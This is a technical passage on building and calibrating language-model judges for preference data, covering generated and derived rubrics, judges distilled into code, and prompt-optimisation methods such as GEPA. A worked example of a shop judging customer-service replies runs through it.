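Having the judge write a fresh rubric for each request can make judging worse, though it would be much easier than using the bank. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) trained two small language models, Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, to reason before choosing between responses. Adding self-written rubrics lowered Tulu3's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 55.0% to 52.8% and raised Qwen3's slightly, from 74.7% to 75.6%.

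The average effects were small, but individual rubrics could raise or lower accuracy considerably. For each of 300 difficult pairs, Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 pick a good and a bad rubric from several that the model had written. Qwen3 scored 61.0% with no rubric, 74.7% with the good ones and 49.3% with the bad ones. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one, so the selection method explains some of this gap. Still, a judge whose accuracy falls well below its no-rubric level must be following the bad criteria.

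C2 trains both the rubric writer and the judge to deal with this, using only preference pairs. The model writes 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 pairs, and the method scores each rubric by the judge's margin, which is the log of the probability the judge gives the right answer minus the log of the probability it gives the wrong one. Suppose the judge without a rubric gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 has a margin of 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 0.3 has a margin of −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because the judge still gets the answer right.

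The strongest helpful and misleading rubrics for each pair become training data. The writer learns to produce helpful rubrics, and the judge learns to label each rubric as helpful or misleading. If the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and the judge gives its verdict without it. Average accuracy rose to 58.3% for Tulu3 and 78.5% for Qwen3. Qwen3 did as well as it had with rubrics from a model four times its size, but Tulu3 scored 70.4% with a larger model's rubrics, so a team that has access to a stronger rubric writer may gain more from using it than from C2.

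Leaving misleading rubrics out of training hurt performance more than removing either the trained writer or the trained judge. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as judging without a rubric, but it still scored two to three points higher when Kawabata and Sugawara used the same number of tokens for repeated votes from the plain judge. Its training labels came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with the inconsistencies in people's choices.

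Rubric-ARM, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, uses a simpler signal. It starts with two copies of Qwen3-8B and trains them to imitate examples, one for writing rubrics and the other for judging. It then trains them in turns. While the writer stays fixed, the judge earns a reward for matching the recorded preference and for addressing every criterion. Then the judge stays fixed, and the writer earns 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the right answer and 0 if not.

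Rubric-ARM trains the judge before the rubric writer in each cycle because an unreliable judge sometimes penalizes the writer for a good rubric and rewards it for a poor one. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy on ten benchmark categories from 74.8% to 72.4%. An earlier system with the same two parts, trained only by imitation, scored 70.1%. In one example, where a user asked whether a thumb war is violent, a competing judge preferred a response about armed conflict, while Rubric-ARM's rubric included a hard rule that the response must address thumb wars.

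However, Rubric-ARM did badly when Sun and colleagues tested it. The released models scored 48.6% on RubricBench, slightly worse than guessing, and replacing the trained judge with a much larger model raised this only to 52.0%. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and RubricBench is deliberately built from misleading pairs, but a score near chance is still a strong reason to test a trained judge on one's own cases before relying on it.

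### Turning a judge into code

A judge can also be distilled into a cheaper evaluator that replaces it. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) has a language model write its judging logic once as Python programs, which then do the scoring.

In their system, PAJAMA, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs from ten broad rubrics, such as relevance and clarity. Each program takes a request and a response and returns a score computed from features such as word overlap, sentence length and hedging words. A program abstains when its scores for the two responses in a pair are too close. Huang and colleagues used up to 500 validation pairs per dataset to set the abstention thresholds and discard weak programs, which left between 8 and 21. The remaining programs vote, and a statistical model weights each vote by the program's estimated reliability.

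Writing the programs cost about $7, compared with an estimated $296 to $364 for having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs. The programs judged 439 pairs a second and averaged 78.1% accuracy on five datasets. GPT-5 reached 85.7% at one pair every ten seconds. A fairer comparison is Gemma-3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, which scored 84.1% at 30 pairs a second. Two of the five datasets use GPT-4's verdicts as the correct answers. On PandaLM, where people labelled the test pairs, the programs scored 70.4% and GPT-4.1 scored 79.9%.

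GPT-4 costs less than two cents a pair, so the shop could judge 1,000 pairs for less than $20 and has little reason to accept the lower accuracy of code. Code makes more sense for millions of judgements, or as a first filter. Huang and colleagues sent the 42% of pairs on which the programs were least confident to OLMo-3-7B. The combination scored 82.2%, slightly better than OLMo-3-7B alone, and was about twice as fast.

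Code is easy to inspect and change, but a change may not have the intended effect. The programs gave bonuses for bullet points and headings, so Huang and colleagues had a coding agent remove them. Adding decorative formatting then changed the verdict in 13.7% of cases, down from 23.1%, but the decorated response won 53.3% of the time, up from 48.9%.

### Choosing a form

The comparison by Xie and colleagues suggests that a reward model needs far more pairs than a written rubric. The shop's 500 training pairs are too few to train a reward model from scratch, but enough to fit weights for perhaps six or eight criteria, provided the criteria are the right ones. A sensible plan is to get the rubric's wording right first, then fit the weights, and keep them only if they beat equal weights on the validation pairs.

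| | Trained weights | Weighted criteria | Prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed | Thousands to millions of pairs | Hundreds of pairs for a few fixed criteria; tens of thousands to learn a large bank of criteria as well | Tens to hundreds of pairs |
| Cost per judgement | Low for a reward model, which outputs one number; higher for a trained judge that writes out its reasoning | At least one judge call, with more text to generate for each extra criterion | One judge call, or two to check both orders |
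| Readability | Poor: the score comes with no reasons, and a trained judge's written reasons may not explain its verdict | Good: each criterion has a score and a visible weight | Good for the instructions, but the balance between criteria stays hidden |
| Ease of correction | Hard: collect more pairs and retrain | Moderate: change a criterion or weight, then refit and validate | Easy to edit, but each edit can affect other verdicts and needs validation |

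## Deriving a rubric from preference pairs

A preference pair records which reply staff chose, but not why. The two replies usually differ in accuracy, length, warmth and much else, and any of these differences could be the reason. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student liked Brown's small classes, and nobody would suggest that the student chose Brown because it comes first in the alphabet. A Bradley–Terry model treats every difference in its input as an equally plausible cause, whereas a language model asked to explain a choice usually gives a sensible reason.

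In most methods for deriving a rubric, a language model proposes reasons why the preferred response won, and a program merges the duplicates. A judge then checks each resulting criterion against labelled pairs, and the method keeps a small set. Most of the difficulty lies in telling good criteria from merely plausible ones.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed this. They started from the judgements and searched for the principles, looking for the constitution c that maximises

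agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p_o stands for people's original choices, and p_M(c) stands for the choices a language model M makes when it follows c. The search has five steps.

1. Propose. For each pair, a language model sees both texts and the choice, and writes several principles, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Cluster. A program turns each principle into a vector and groups principles with similar vectors.
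3. Sample. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. Test. For every pair, a language model records whether each principle favours the first text, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. Filter. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

Testing and filtering mattered most. Findeis and colleagues built 30 artificial pairs from three arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. A judge using the derived principles reproduced 86.7% of the choices. When they skipped testing and filtering and picked principles at random, the figure fell to 51.7%, about chance. The judge saw the same 30 pairs that had supplied the principles, so this experiment shows that the method can recover a hidden rule, but not that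 the rule will work on new pairs.

Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 human preference pairs in the AlpacaEval dataset and tested them on 65 others. The principles lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people from 72.6% to 68.5%. GPT-4o already agreed with most of the annotators' preferences, and a short list of principles probably made it overlook things it would otherwise have considered. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the response people had rejected counted as the better one. The principles raised GPT-4o's agreement with these labels from about 27% to 66.4%. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39.5% with the same principles, so a weaker judge may be unable to follow a rubric that conflicts with its default preferences.

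A derived rubric is therefore most useful where staff want something that a language model wouldn't assume. On ordinary questions of quality, the rubric may make the judge worse, so the shop's team should always include a judge with no rubric among its candidates.

Quite different constitutions can also fit the same data equally well, and a principle that predicts people's choices may not be the reason for them. In three of six runs on the ordinary AlpacaEval preferences, the constitution included a principle favouring wordy or redundant responses, though the annotators probably never meant to reward padding. A reward model trained on the same pairs could learn the same bias, but it would be harder to notice.

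### From one pair of replies to a criterion

Suppose a customer asks whether the shop will take back headphones bought 41 days ago. Reply A explains in two sentences that the 30-day return period for electronics has ended, and links to the guarantee form in case the headphones are faulty. Reply B is longer and warmer, and invites the customer to send the headphones back because the shop accepts returns for 60 days. Staff prefer reply A. A language model looks at the pair and proposes three criteria:

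- Prefer the reply that refuses to take back headphones after 30 days.
- Prefer the shorter reply.
- Prefer the reply that gives the correct return period.

Other pairs produce criteria close to the last one, such as "gives the right delivery charge" and "doesn't promise a refund that the policy rules out". Roy and colleagues have a model rewrite each group of similar criteria as a single one, because picking one at random would lose the others. Here the combined criterion might be "prefer the reply whose statements about returns, refunds and delivery match the shop's written policy".

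All three criteria favour reply A, so the original pair can't separate them. The team needs other pairs for that. It could use 300 of its 500 training pairs to propose criteria and the remaining 200 to check them, which leaves the validation set untouched. The results might look like this:

| Criterion | Pairs where it favours one reply | Right | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to take back headphones after 30 days | 3 | 3 | 0 | +3 |
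| Is shorter | 180 | 72 | 108 | −36 |
| Matches the written policy | 70 | 60 | 10 | +50 |

The 10% rule removes the headphones criterion, which is never wrong but is too specific to be worth a line in the prompt. Such criteria do get through in practice. One of the rules that Krishnan and colleagues derived from 20 pairs of general conversations was to give specific food recommendations and avoid suggesting non-food items.

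The length criterion separates the replies in almost every pair, but it favours the rejected reply. This also happens with real data. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "is more concise and structured" on 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on AI responses. It applied to 95.5% of the pairs and picked the preferred response in only 42.9% of those. A method that ranks criteria by how often they distinguish two responses will keep such criteria. Roy and colleagues found this problem in their own method. When they kept only the criteria that usually favoured the preferred response, their judges' average accuracy rose from 65.0% to 68.6%.

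Staff preferred the longer reply in 108 of the 180 pairs, but they probably don't value length for its own sake. Rather than reverse the criterion to prefer longer replies, the team should read some of those 108 pairs to see what the longer replies contain. If they answer every question in the customer's message, the next criterion to test is whether a reply does so.

The policy criterion can stay in the rubric only if the judge prompt includes the policy's text, because the judge can't check a reply against a policy it isn't given.

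### Better proposals and shorter lists

The model that proposes the criteria is told which response won, so it can present any feature of the winner as a strength. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes this as a weakness of criteria derived from preferred and rejected examples, and starts from a written set of principles instead. Before looking at anyone's choice, Wojtowicz and colleagues ask for reasons to choose each side.

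*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes the reasons harder to invent. A model first analyses each response and has to quote the part of the request at issue and the matching passage of the response. It then writes criteria from the differences between the two analyses, and a filter discards any set of criteria that doesn't lead a judge to the human's choice. In the shop's example, the analysis of reply B would have to quote the 60-day promise, which makes the resulting criterion more likely to concern accuracy rather than tone.

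Lists of criteria also tend to be longer than necessary. Liu and colleagues took an existing dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria, deleted a few of the criteria at random, and retrained an evaluator on the rest. Its accuracy, originally 95.65%, changed by at most 0.42 percentage points. If the deleted criteria were useful, they were redundant with the ones that remained.

### Auto-Rubric: checking each pair, then selecting for variety

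Auto-Rubric, a method from Xie and colleagues, begins by working on one preference pair at a time. A language model writes criteria meant to explain why one response was preferred, and a judge applies them to the pair without being told which one that was. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model receives feedback on the mistake and revises the criteria, up to ten times. On human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, the judge chose correctly 86.1% of the time with the first drafts and 95.8% after repeated revision.

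These percentages come from the same pairs that produced the criteria. For a fairer test, Xie and colleagues used separate benchmarks, and also ran the method without the checking step, so that the model revised its criteria blindly. On RewardBench 2, a judge scored 79.8% with unrevised criteria, 82.0% with blindly revised criteria, and 82.3% with the full method. On RM-Bench, blind revision didn't help, while the full method gained two points. The checking step is therefore worth having, though on RewardBench 2 most of the benefit came from giving the model a second attempt.

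Auto-Rubric next has to choose a small set from a large and repetitive pool. It turns each criterion into a vector and measures the variety of a set R by its coding rate:

C(R) = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

The columns of E are the vectors of the criteria in R, |R| is the number of criteria, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant det grows with the volume that the vectors span. Criteria with different meanings have vectors that point in different directions, so they span a large volume. A second version of the same criterion adds very little volume because its vector points almost the same way as the first.

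With vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, a single criterion has a coding rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding an unrelated (orthogonal) criterion raises the rate to ½ ln 9, or 1.10, while adding a near-copy with a cosine similarity of 0.95 raises it only to 0.84. Adding an exact copy of one criterion to a set of two unrelated ones lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the copy adds no volume but increases |R|.

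Finding the best possible set would mean trying every combination, so Auto-Rubric uses a greedy search. At each step it adds the criterion r with the largest gain,

Δ(r, R) = C(R ∪ {r}) − C(R)

and it stops when no criterion would add at least 0.002. Xie and colleagues fed in ten pairs at a time, mixing the new criteria with those already selected. By the sixth batch the gain had turned negative, and the method stopped after the seventh, which is where the figure of 70 pairs comes from. A language model then arranged about 60 surviving criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clear structure, each with a few concrete checks.

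Selecting criteria by coding rate beat random selection by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 on RM-Bench. But the formula does not take people's choices into account. If a criterion such as "prefer the reply that mentions the weather" happened to fit its own pair, it would score well because nothing else in the pool resembles it. Inverse Constitutional AI checks each principle against all the pairs and would probably reject this one. A team could easily combine the methods by first testing every criterion on other pairs, then using the coding rate to remove redundant ones from those that pass.

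### Coverage, precision and contribution

Xie and colleagues describe each part of a finished rubric with three measures. Using N labelled pairs:

- coverage = (pairs on which the criterion alone favours one response) / N
- precision = (pairs on which it favours the right response) / (pairs on which it favours either)
- contribution = accuracy of the whole rubric − accuracy of the rubric without this criterion

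The shop's policy criterion favours one reply in 70 of 200 pairs and is right in 60 of them, so its coverage is 35% and its precision is 86%. If the full rubric agrees with staff on 77% of pairs and the rubric without this criterion agrees on 71%, the criterion contributes 6 percentage points. A criterion with high precision can contribute nothing if another criterion already favours the same replies.

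In the rubric that Xie and colleagues derived from HelpSteer3, the heading on clarity and structure had 97.9% coverage, 65.1% precision and a contribution of 7.1 points. The heading on keeping to the story and context had lower coverage, at 71.9%, but the highest precision, at 68.2%, and contributed 3.7 points. They calculated these figures on test pairs, which is fine for describing a finished rubric but not for choosing its criteria.

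### What the 70 pairs added

On RewardBench 2, the judge with the 70-pair rubric scored 80.91%, compared with 78.20% for the reward model trained on 26 million pairs. Xie and colleagues describe this as requiring about 370,000 times less data. That ratio counts only the preference pairs from the final stage and leaves out most of what made the judge accurate.

The largest omission is the judge's own pretraining, which was enough for Qwen3-8B to score 74.37% with no rubric. The rubric added 6.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model of the same size, gained much less, scoring 43.80% without a rubric and 45.36% with the one learned from HelpSteer3.

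The 70 pairs also look less important when the results are compared with those from other prompts. Qwen3-8B already beat the reward model with the handwritten prompt adapted from Arena-Hard, which needed no preference pairs. It scored 78.93% with that prompt and 79.73% with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. Across four benchmarks, Auto-Rubric's average was 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than Inverse Constitutional AI's for five of the six judge models, and lower for the sixth.

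Two further differences favoured the judge. Qwen3-32B, a model four times the judge's size, wrote the rubric, which may therefore contain some of the larger model's knowledge. The judge also reasoned through each RewardBench 2 question ten times and took a majority vote, which uses far more compute than a single pass through a reward model.

The choice of preference pairs made surprisingly little difference for Xie and colleagues. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.6% with a rubric from HelpSteer3, which people labelled, and 84.4% with one from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. Both rubrics cover accuracy, following instructions, clarity and thoroughness, which almost anyone would include. They may work mainly by prompting the judge to check qualities it can already assess. That is useful on a general benchmark, but a judge won't learn the shop's returns policy from such a rubric, or how its staff like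 to handle complaints.

The version for images, *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, drops the coding rate and instead has a model organise the criteria that pass the check. It discards any that still fail after repeated revision. The rubrics raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, by 3.0 to 6.3 points on four tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was more accurate to begin with, gained 1.7 to 3.8 points.

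### Spec learning: rules from 20 pairs

Krishnan and colleagues use only 20 pairs, and they mainly aim to improve responses rather than judge them. In their method, which they call spec learning, a language model proposes principles from the pairs. A program merges similar principles, checks them on held-out pairs with the responses in both orders, and ranks them by combining how often they apply with how often they are right. Another language model turns the top-ranked principles into a prompt of 150 to 300 words that tells a model how to write its responses.

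One of their experiments does test the principles as a way of judging. A judge counted how many principles each response in a held-out pair satisfied, and the response with the higher count won. Average accuracy over five datasets was 80.6%, compared with 77.3% for the same judge without the principles. The datasets covered code correctness, code security, therapy conversations, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and admitting the limits of one's knowledge.

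Nearly all of the improvement came from secure code, where accuracy rose from 45.0% to 66.7%. The principles also helped slightly with correct code and therapy, but they lowered accuracy on Stack Exchange from 74.0% to 69.0% and on the knowledge-limits dataset from 77.3% to 72.7%. Excluding secure code, the principles lowered average accuracy from 85.3% to 84.1%. This fits Findeis and colleagues' finding that written principles help when the judge would otherwise get the task wrong, but can reduce accuracy when it would already get the task right. Counting principles also weights them equally, which may explain some of the losses.

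For writing responses, Krishnan and colleagues compared their prompts with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a model's weights to fit preference pairs without a separate reward model. They trained the DPO model on 1,000 pairs. On varied requests from general helpfulness data, a judge preferred the prompted model to the unmodified one in 55% of cases. With only 100 requests, that result is compatible with no improvement. The DPO model won 70% of its comparisons with the unmodified one.

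Krishnan and colleagues conclude that no short list of rules could cover such varied requests. This is plausible, but the judge was unreliable on this dataset. It preferred the prompted model to the fine-tuned one in 58% of cases, even though the fine-tuned model had done better than the prompted one against the unmodified model. Its verdicts also formed cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) about as often as random verdicts would. The shop's messages are much less varied. If one rubric still can't handle refunds, delivery and complaints, the team has enough pairs to try a separate rubric for each.

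### How much depends on the sample

To see which 20 pairs work best, Krishnan and colleagues used a model to rate the quality of every response. They compared a random sample with four other selections: the pairs with the best preferred responses, the worst preferred responses, the largest quality gap between the two responses, and the smallest gap. They measured the share of requests on which a judge preferred the prompted model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over the same five datasets. When the final prompt was a flowing paragraph, random pairs scored highest at 0.698, well ahead of the largest-gap pairs, which came second at 0.576. When it was a numbered list, the smallest-gap pairs scored highest at 0.584, and random pairs scored only 0.466.

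With random pairs from the therapy dataset, the paragraph won 60% of comparisons and the list won 11%. The wording of the final prompt can therefore matter as much as the choice of pairs. The same model, Gemma 4 31B, both proposed the principles and judged the results in these experiments, which is a reason for caution.

Krishnan and colleagues then varied the number of pairs, always choosing them at random and writing the prompt as a paragraph. The seven-dataset average below covers the five datasets already mentioned, plus mathematics and general helpfulness.

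| Share of comparisons won against the fine-tuned model | 10 pairs | 15 pairs | 20 pairs | 30 pairs | 40 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five datasets | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Average of all seven | 0.639 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.581 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
| Knowledge limits only | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Therapy only | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

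Krishnan and colleagues chose 20 pairs because the average peaks there, and the peak is higher in the five-dataset average they quote in support. But the results in the lower rows don't look like the effect of adding information. On the knowledge-limits dataset, going from 20 pairs to 30 turned a prompt that nearly always won into one that usually lost. That drop is far too large to be explained by the number of test requests, so it must come from which pairs happened to be in the sample or which rules the model happened to write. Auto-Rubric was much steadier, perhaps because its rubrics are so general. Over five runs with different pairs, Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

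The shop's team should do more than one run. It could derive five rubrics from five random samples of its training pairs and compare them on the validation set. Criteria that appear in most of the runs are safer to keep than those that appear in only one.

### Letting people correct the reasons

If two criteria always favour the same reply, the team cannot separate them by checking against people's choices. For example, if the more accurate reply in every training pair is also the more polite one, the team has to ask staff which quality they care about.

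Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this kind of correction with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. After each choice, participants saw a few statements about what the choice suggested they liked. They could keep each statement, remove it, or change its strength on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". These corrections improved predictions of the same people's later choices compared with using the choices alone. Correcting statements about one's own tastes is easier than agreeing on a standard for a whole shop, but the procedure takes little time. For the 100 or so training pairs where staff have already written their reasons, the team can compare those reasons with the model's proposals and discard any criterion that staff don't recognise.

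## Improving a judge prompt by repeated revision

Even with the shop team's rubric in its prompt, the judge will still disagree with staff on some pairs. The team can read those pairs, work out what the prompt leaves out and edit it by hand. A prompt optimiser automates this by using a second language model to rewrite the prompt.

1. The judge applies the current prompt to a batch of labelled training cases.
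2. The program picks out the cases where the judge's verdict differs from the human label.
3. The second model receives the current prompt, these cases, the judge's verdicts and the labels, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The judge applies the revised prompt to labelled cases, and the program scores the result.
5. The program chooses which prompt to revise next and starts again.

For example, the judge might rank a warm reply that guarantees delivery by Friday above a plain one that gives the courier's estimate, even though staff preferred the plain one. The second model could add a line to the prompt instructing the judge to penalise promises the shop can't be sure of keeping.

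In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2026) told the second model to make the smallest change that would correct the errors, to write rules that generalise, and never to copy a real example into the prompt. The last instruction guards against overfitting to the training cases.

### What the search tries to maximise

With preference pairs, the usual objective is agreement. For N labelled pairs, the optimiser looks for the prompt p that maximises

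A(p) = (1/N) · Σ 1[J(xᵢ, aᵢ, bᵢ; p) = yᵢ]

Here J is the judge's choice between replies aᵢ and bᵢ to message xᵢ, yᵢ is the staff's choice, and 1[…] equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

When people have given scores instead, two objectives are common. One is to minimise the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's score and the person's. The other is to maximise Spearman correlation, which measures how well the judge's ranking of the responses matches the human ranking.

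These objectives can favour different prompts. Suppose staff score four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5. A judge that scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5 has a perfect Spearman correlation and a mean error of 1 point. A judge that gives every reply a 3 has the same mean error, but its scores can't be used to rank the replies. Correlation is the better objective if the shop only wants to rank replies. If the shop wants a person to check every draft that scores below a fixed threshold, the judge also needs a low error.

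### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe a widely used version of this loop, *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto). It creates new prompts from parent prompts, which it picks from a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt matches on every case and beats on at least one. They built it for prompts that carry out tasks, but it works equally well for judge prompts if each case is scored by agreement with the human label.

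GEPA divides the labelled examples into a feedback set to learn from and a validation set. The shop would use its 500 training pairs as the feedback set and its 200 validation pairs as the validation set.

1. Score the starting prompt on every validation case and record the result for each case separately.
2. Choose a parent. For each validation case, find the highest score so far and every candidate that achieved it. Remove any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. Draw a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of cases on which it has the top score.
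3. Reflect on a minibatch. The judge runs the parent prompt on a few random feedback cases. The second model reads the judge's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, and revises the prompt.
4. Check the revision on the same minibatch. GEPA discards it unless its average score there is higher than the parent's.
5. Score the surviving revision on every validation case and add it to the pool of candidates.
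6. Repeat until the budget of judge runs is spent, then return the candidate with the highest average validation score.

Suppose the shop has three candidate prompts and four validation cases, and a score of 1 means that the judge agreed with staff.

| Prompt | Refund | Late parcel | Faulty headphones | Complaint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
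| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The top score on every case is 1. A and C both get it on the refund and the late parcel, A and B both get it on the headphones, and only B gets it on the complaint. GEPA removes C because A scores at least as well on every case and better on the headphones. A then has the top score on three cases and B on two, so GEPA picks A to revise with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. B and C have the same average, but only B gets the complaint right, and a revision of B might keep that strength while fixing its mistakes on other cases. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would return A.

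An optimiser that always revises the best prompt so far would keep revising A. Agrawal and colleagues compared this approach with choosing prompts from the frontier, using Qwen3-8B on four tasks. The average test score rose by 12.4 points when GEPA chose prompts to revise from the frontier and by 6.1 points when it always revised the best one. It rose by 5.1 points with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of top-scoring prompts (four in this comparison).

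The frontier is less selective with preference pairs, where each case is either right or wrong. Among 200 pairs, even a poor prompt will usually get some pair right that a better one misses, so GEPA will rarely remove a prompt. If two prompts on the frontier agree with staff on 150 and 140 pairs, GEPA picks them about 52% and 48% of the time. A mislabelled pair can also keep a bad prompt on the frontier, because a prompt that reproduces the mistake gets the top score on that pair.

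The minibatch also needs to be large enough to include some of the judge's errors. If the judge already agrees with staff on 80% of pairs, a random minibatch of three will contain no disagreements about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and then no revision can score higher than the parent on that minibatch. With ten pairs, this happens only 11% of the time. When Pan and colleagues varied the number of errors they showed to the second model, 10 to 15 generally worked best.

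Step 4 is a weak filter because it uses the cases the second model has just seen. In *AdaGEPA*, a 2026 follow-up, Chen, Wang and Chen point out that a revision can pass this check and still do no better than its parent on the full validation set. GEPA keeps such a revision in the pool, although stricter acceptance rules are possible.

AdaGEPA changes which cases the second model sees. It looks up where the parent prompt does badly and swaps at most one case in the minibatch for one that targets the weakness. With the same budget, this gave higher average validation scores than random minibatches on six tasks, none of which involved judging. Filling the whole minibatch with hard or neglected cases sped up early progress, but the advantage didn't reliably last. If the shop's judge struggles with complaints, the team could therefore make sure each minibatch contains one complaint and choose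 the other cases at random.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest attaching human explanations to the training examples as written feedback, so the shop can use the reasons its staff wrote for about 100 pairs.

Most of the cost is validation. Suppose the shop runs 40 rounds with minibatches of ten, and 15 revisions pass the check. The judge makes 200 judgements to score the starting prompt, 800 on minibatches and 3,000 to validate those 15 revisions. At two cents each, the 4,000 judgements cost $80, plus the smaller cost of 40 rewrites.

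Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks, including competition mathematics and questions that require several documents. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average test score from 53.0 to 65.2, while MIPROv2, an older optimiser that searches over instructions and worked examples together, reached 58.7. Prompts that GEPA optimised for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's score to 62.0 without being modified, which suggests that a team may not have to start again when it replaces its judge model. These gains are large and were measured on separate test sets, but tasks with checkable answers give a cleaner signal than human preferences do.

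### Searching over the parts of the prompt

A judge prompt also involves choices that have little to do with the wording of the rubric, such as the scoring scale and whether the judge explains itself before giving a score. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *HPSS*, listed eight such components with two to six options each:

- the scoring scale, from 1–3 up to 1–100
- the number of human-scored examples: 0, 3, 5 or 10
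- human-written criteria, criteria the judge writes itself, or none
- whether the judge first writes its own reference answer
- whether it explains its score, and whether the explanation comes before or after
- whether it follows evaluation steps that it has written
- whether it writes extra criteria for each case
- the order of the task description, the rules and the text to be judged

The options for the prompt's components give 12,960 combinations, and HPSS tries only 71. It starts with the judge prompt from MT-Bench and changes one component at a time, which takes 21 prompts including the original. From the results, it estimates each option's advantage, which is how much better the judge does with that option than with the average option for the same component. Most later trials change one component, favouring options that have a high estimated advantage or have rarely been tried. The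 others go directly to the untried combination with the highest total advantage.

Wen and colleagues searched on half of each dataset and tested on the other half. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average Spearman correlation with human ratings on test data rose from 0.432 to 0.564 for summaries and from 0.562 to 0.740 for dialogue. A greedy search over the same options reached 0.531 for summaries and 0.668 for dialogue. Across all their tasks and both judge models, HPSS improved the correlation over the MT-Bench prompt by an average of 29.4%.

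The best options depended on the judge and the task. On average, GPT-4o-mini did best with ten examples and Qwen2.5-14B with three, but the results varied so much between tasks that these averages are a poor guide. More consistently, a three-point scale did worse than a ten-point one, and asking the judge to write a reference answer along with its rating usually made the ratings worse. Adding examples can also make a judge worse. In *Auto-Prompt Ensemble for LLM Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), it lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the labels on part of RewardBench from 87.2% to 82.0%, which is a reason to always include a prompt with no examples among the candidates.

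### Editing some blocks and freezing others

A long judge prompt usually has some sections that an optimiser should not change, such as the output format or the text of a returns policy. *SPLICE* divides the prompt into blocks and lets the developer freeze any of them. For each unfrozen block, a language model writes notes on what is going wrong and what is working, so that the next edit is less likely to remove something useful. The program keeps several candidates at once and compares old prompts with their revisions, so the top candidate's recorded validation score never falls.

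This kind of search helped in the judging experiment where simply sampling new prompts had made the judges worse. On HelpSteer2 responses, it raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.555 for the handwritten rubric to 0.674. The improved rubrics included, for example, an instruction not to lower the overall score for brevity or simple language.

These figures come from the same 400 examples that the search used to choose its prompts, and *SPLICE* reports no separate test result. In a sentiment-classification experiment with a test set, a search gained 5.9 points on the selection data but 0.1 on the test data. The average rise of 0.119 across six judges is probably too large to be luck alone, but the improvement on new responses could be considerably smaller.

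*SPLICE* also tested whether freezing is necessary. The prompt for a sentiment classifier contained a rule to send any text mentioning "film" or "movie" to a person, but obeying it did not improve the score. When the optimiser could edit the rule, it reworded or deleted it in 98.2% of candidates. Telling it not to edit the rule reduced this only to 72.8%. Freezing kept the rule's text intact, but the classifier's rate of obeying it still fell from 96.5% before optimisation to 66.8% after, apparently because the edited text around the rule weakened its effect.

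The same could easily happen to a judge. Suppose the shop's rubric fails any reply that reveals another customer's address, but staff missed this fault when labeling a few training pairs. Deleting the rule would then raise the judge's agreement with their labels. The team should freeze rules like this one and keep some test cases that check whether the judge still applies them.

### Adding criteria that vote

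Another option is to keep the original judge unchanged and add a set of extra criteria. Li and colleagues argue that judges often fail because they overlook an important quality that they could assess if prompted. Their method, Auto-Prompt Ensemble, learns the missing criteria from the judge's mistakes.

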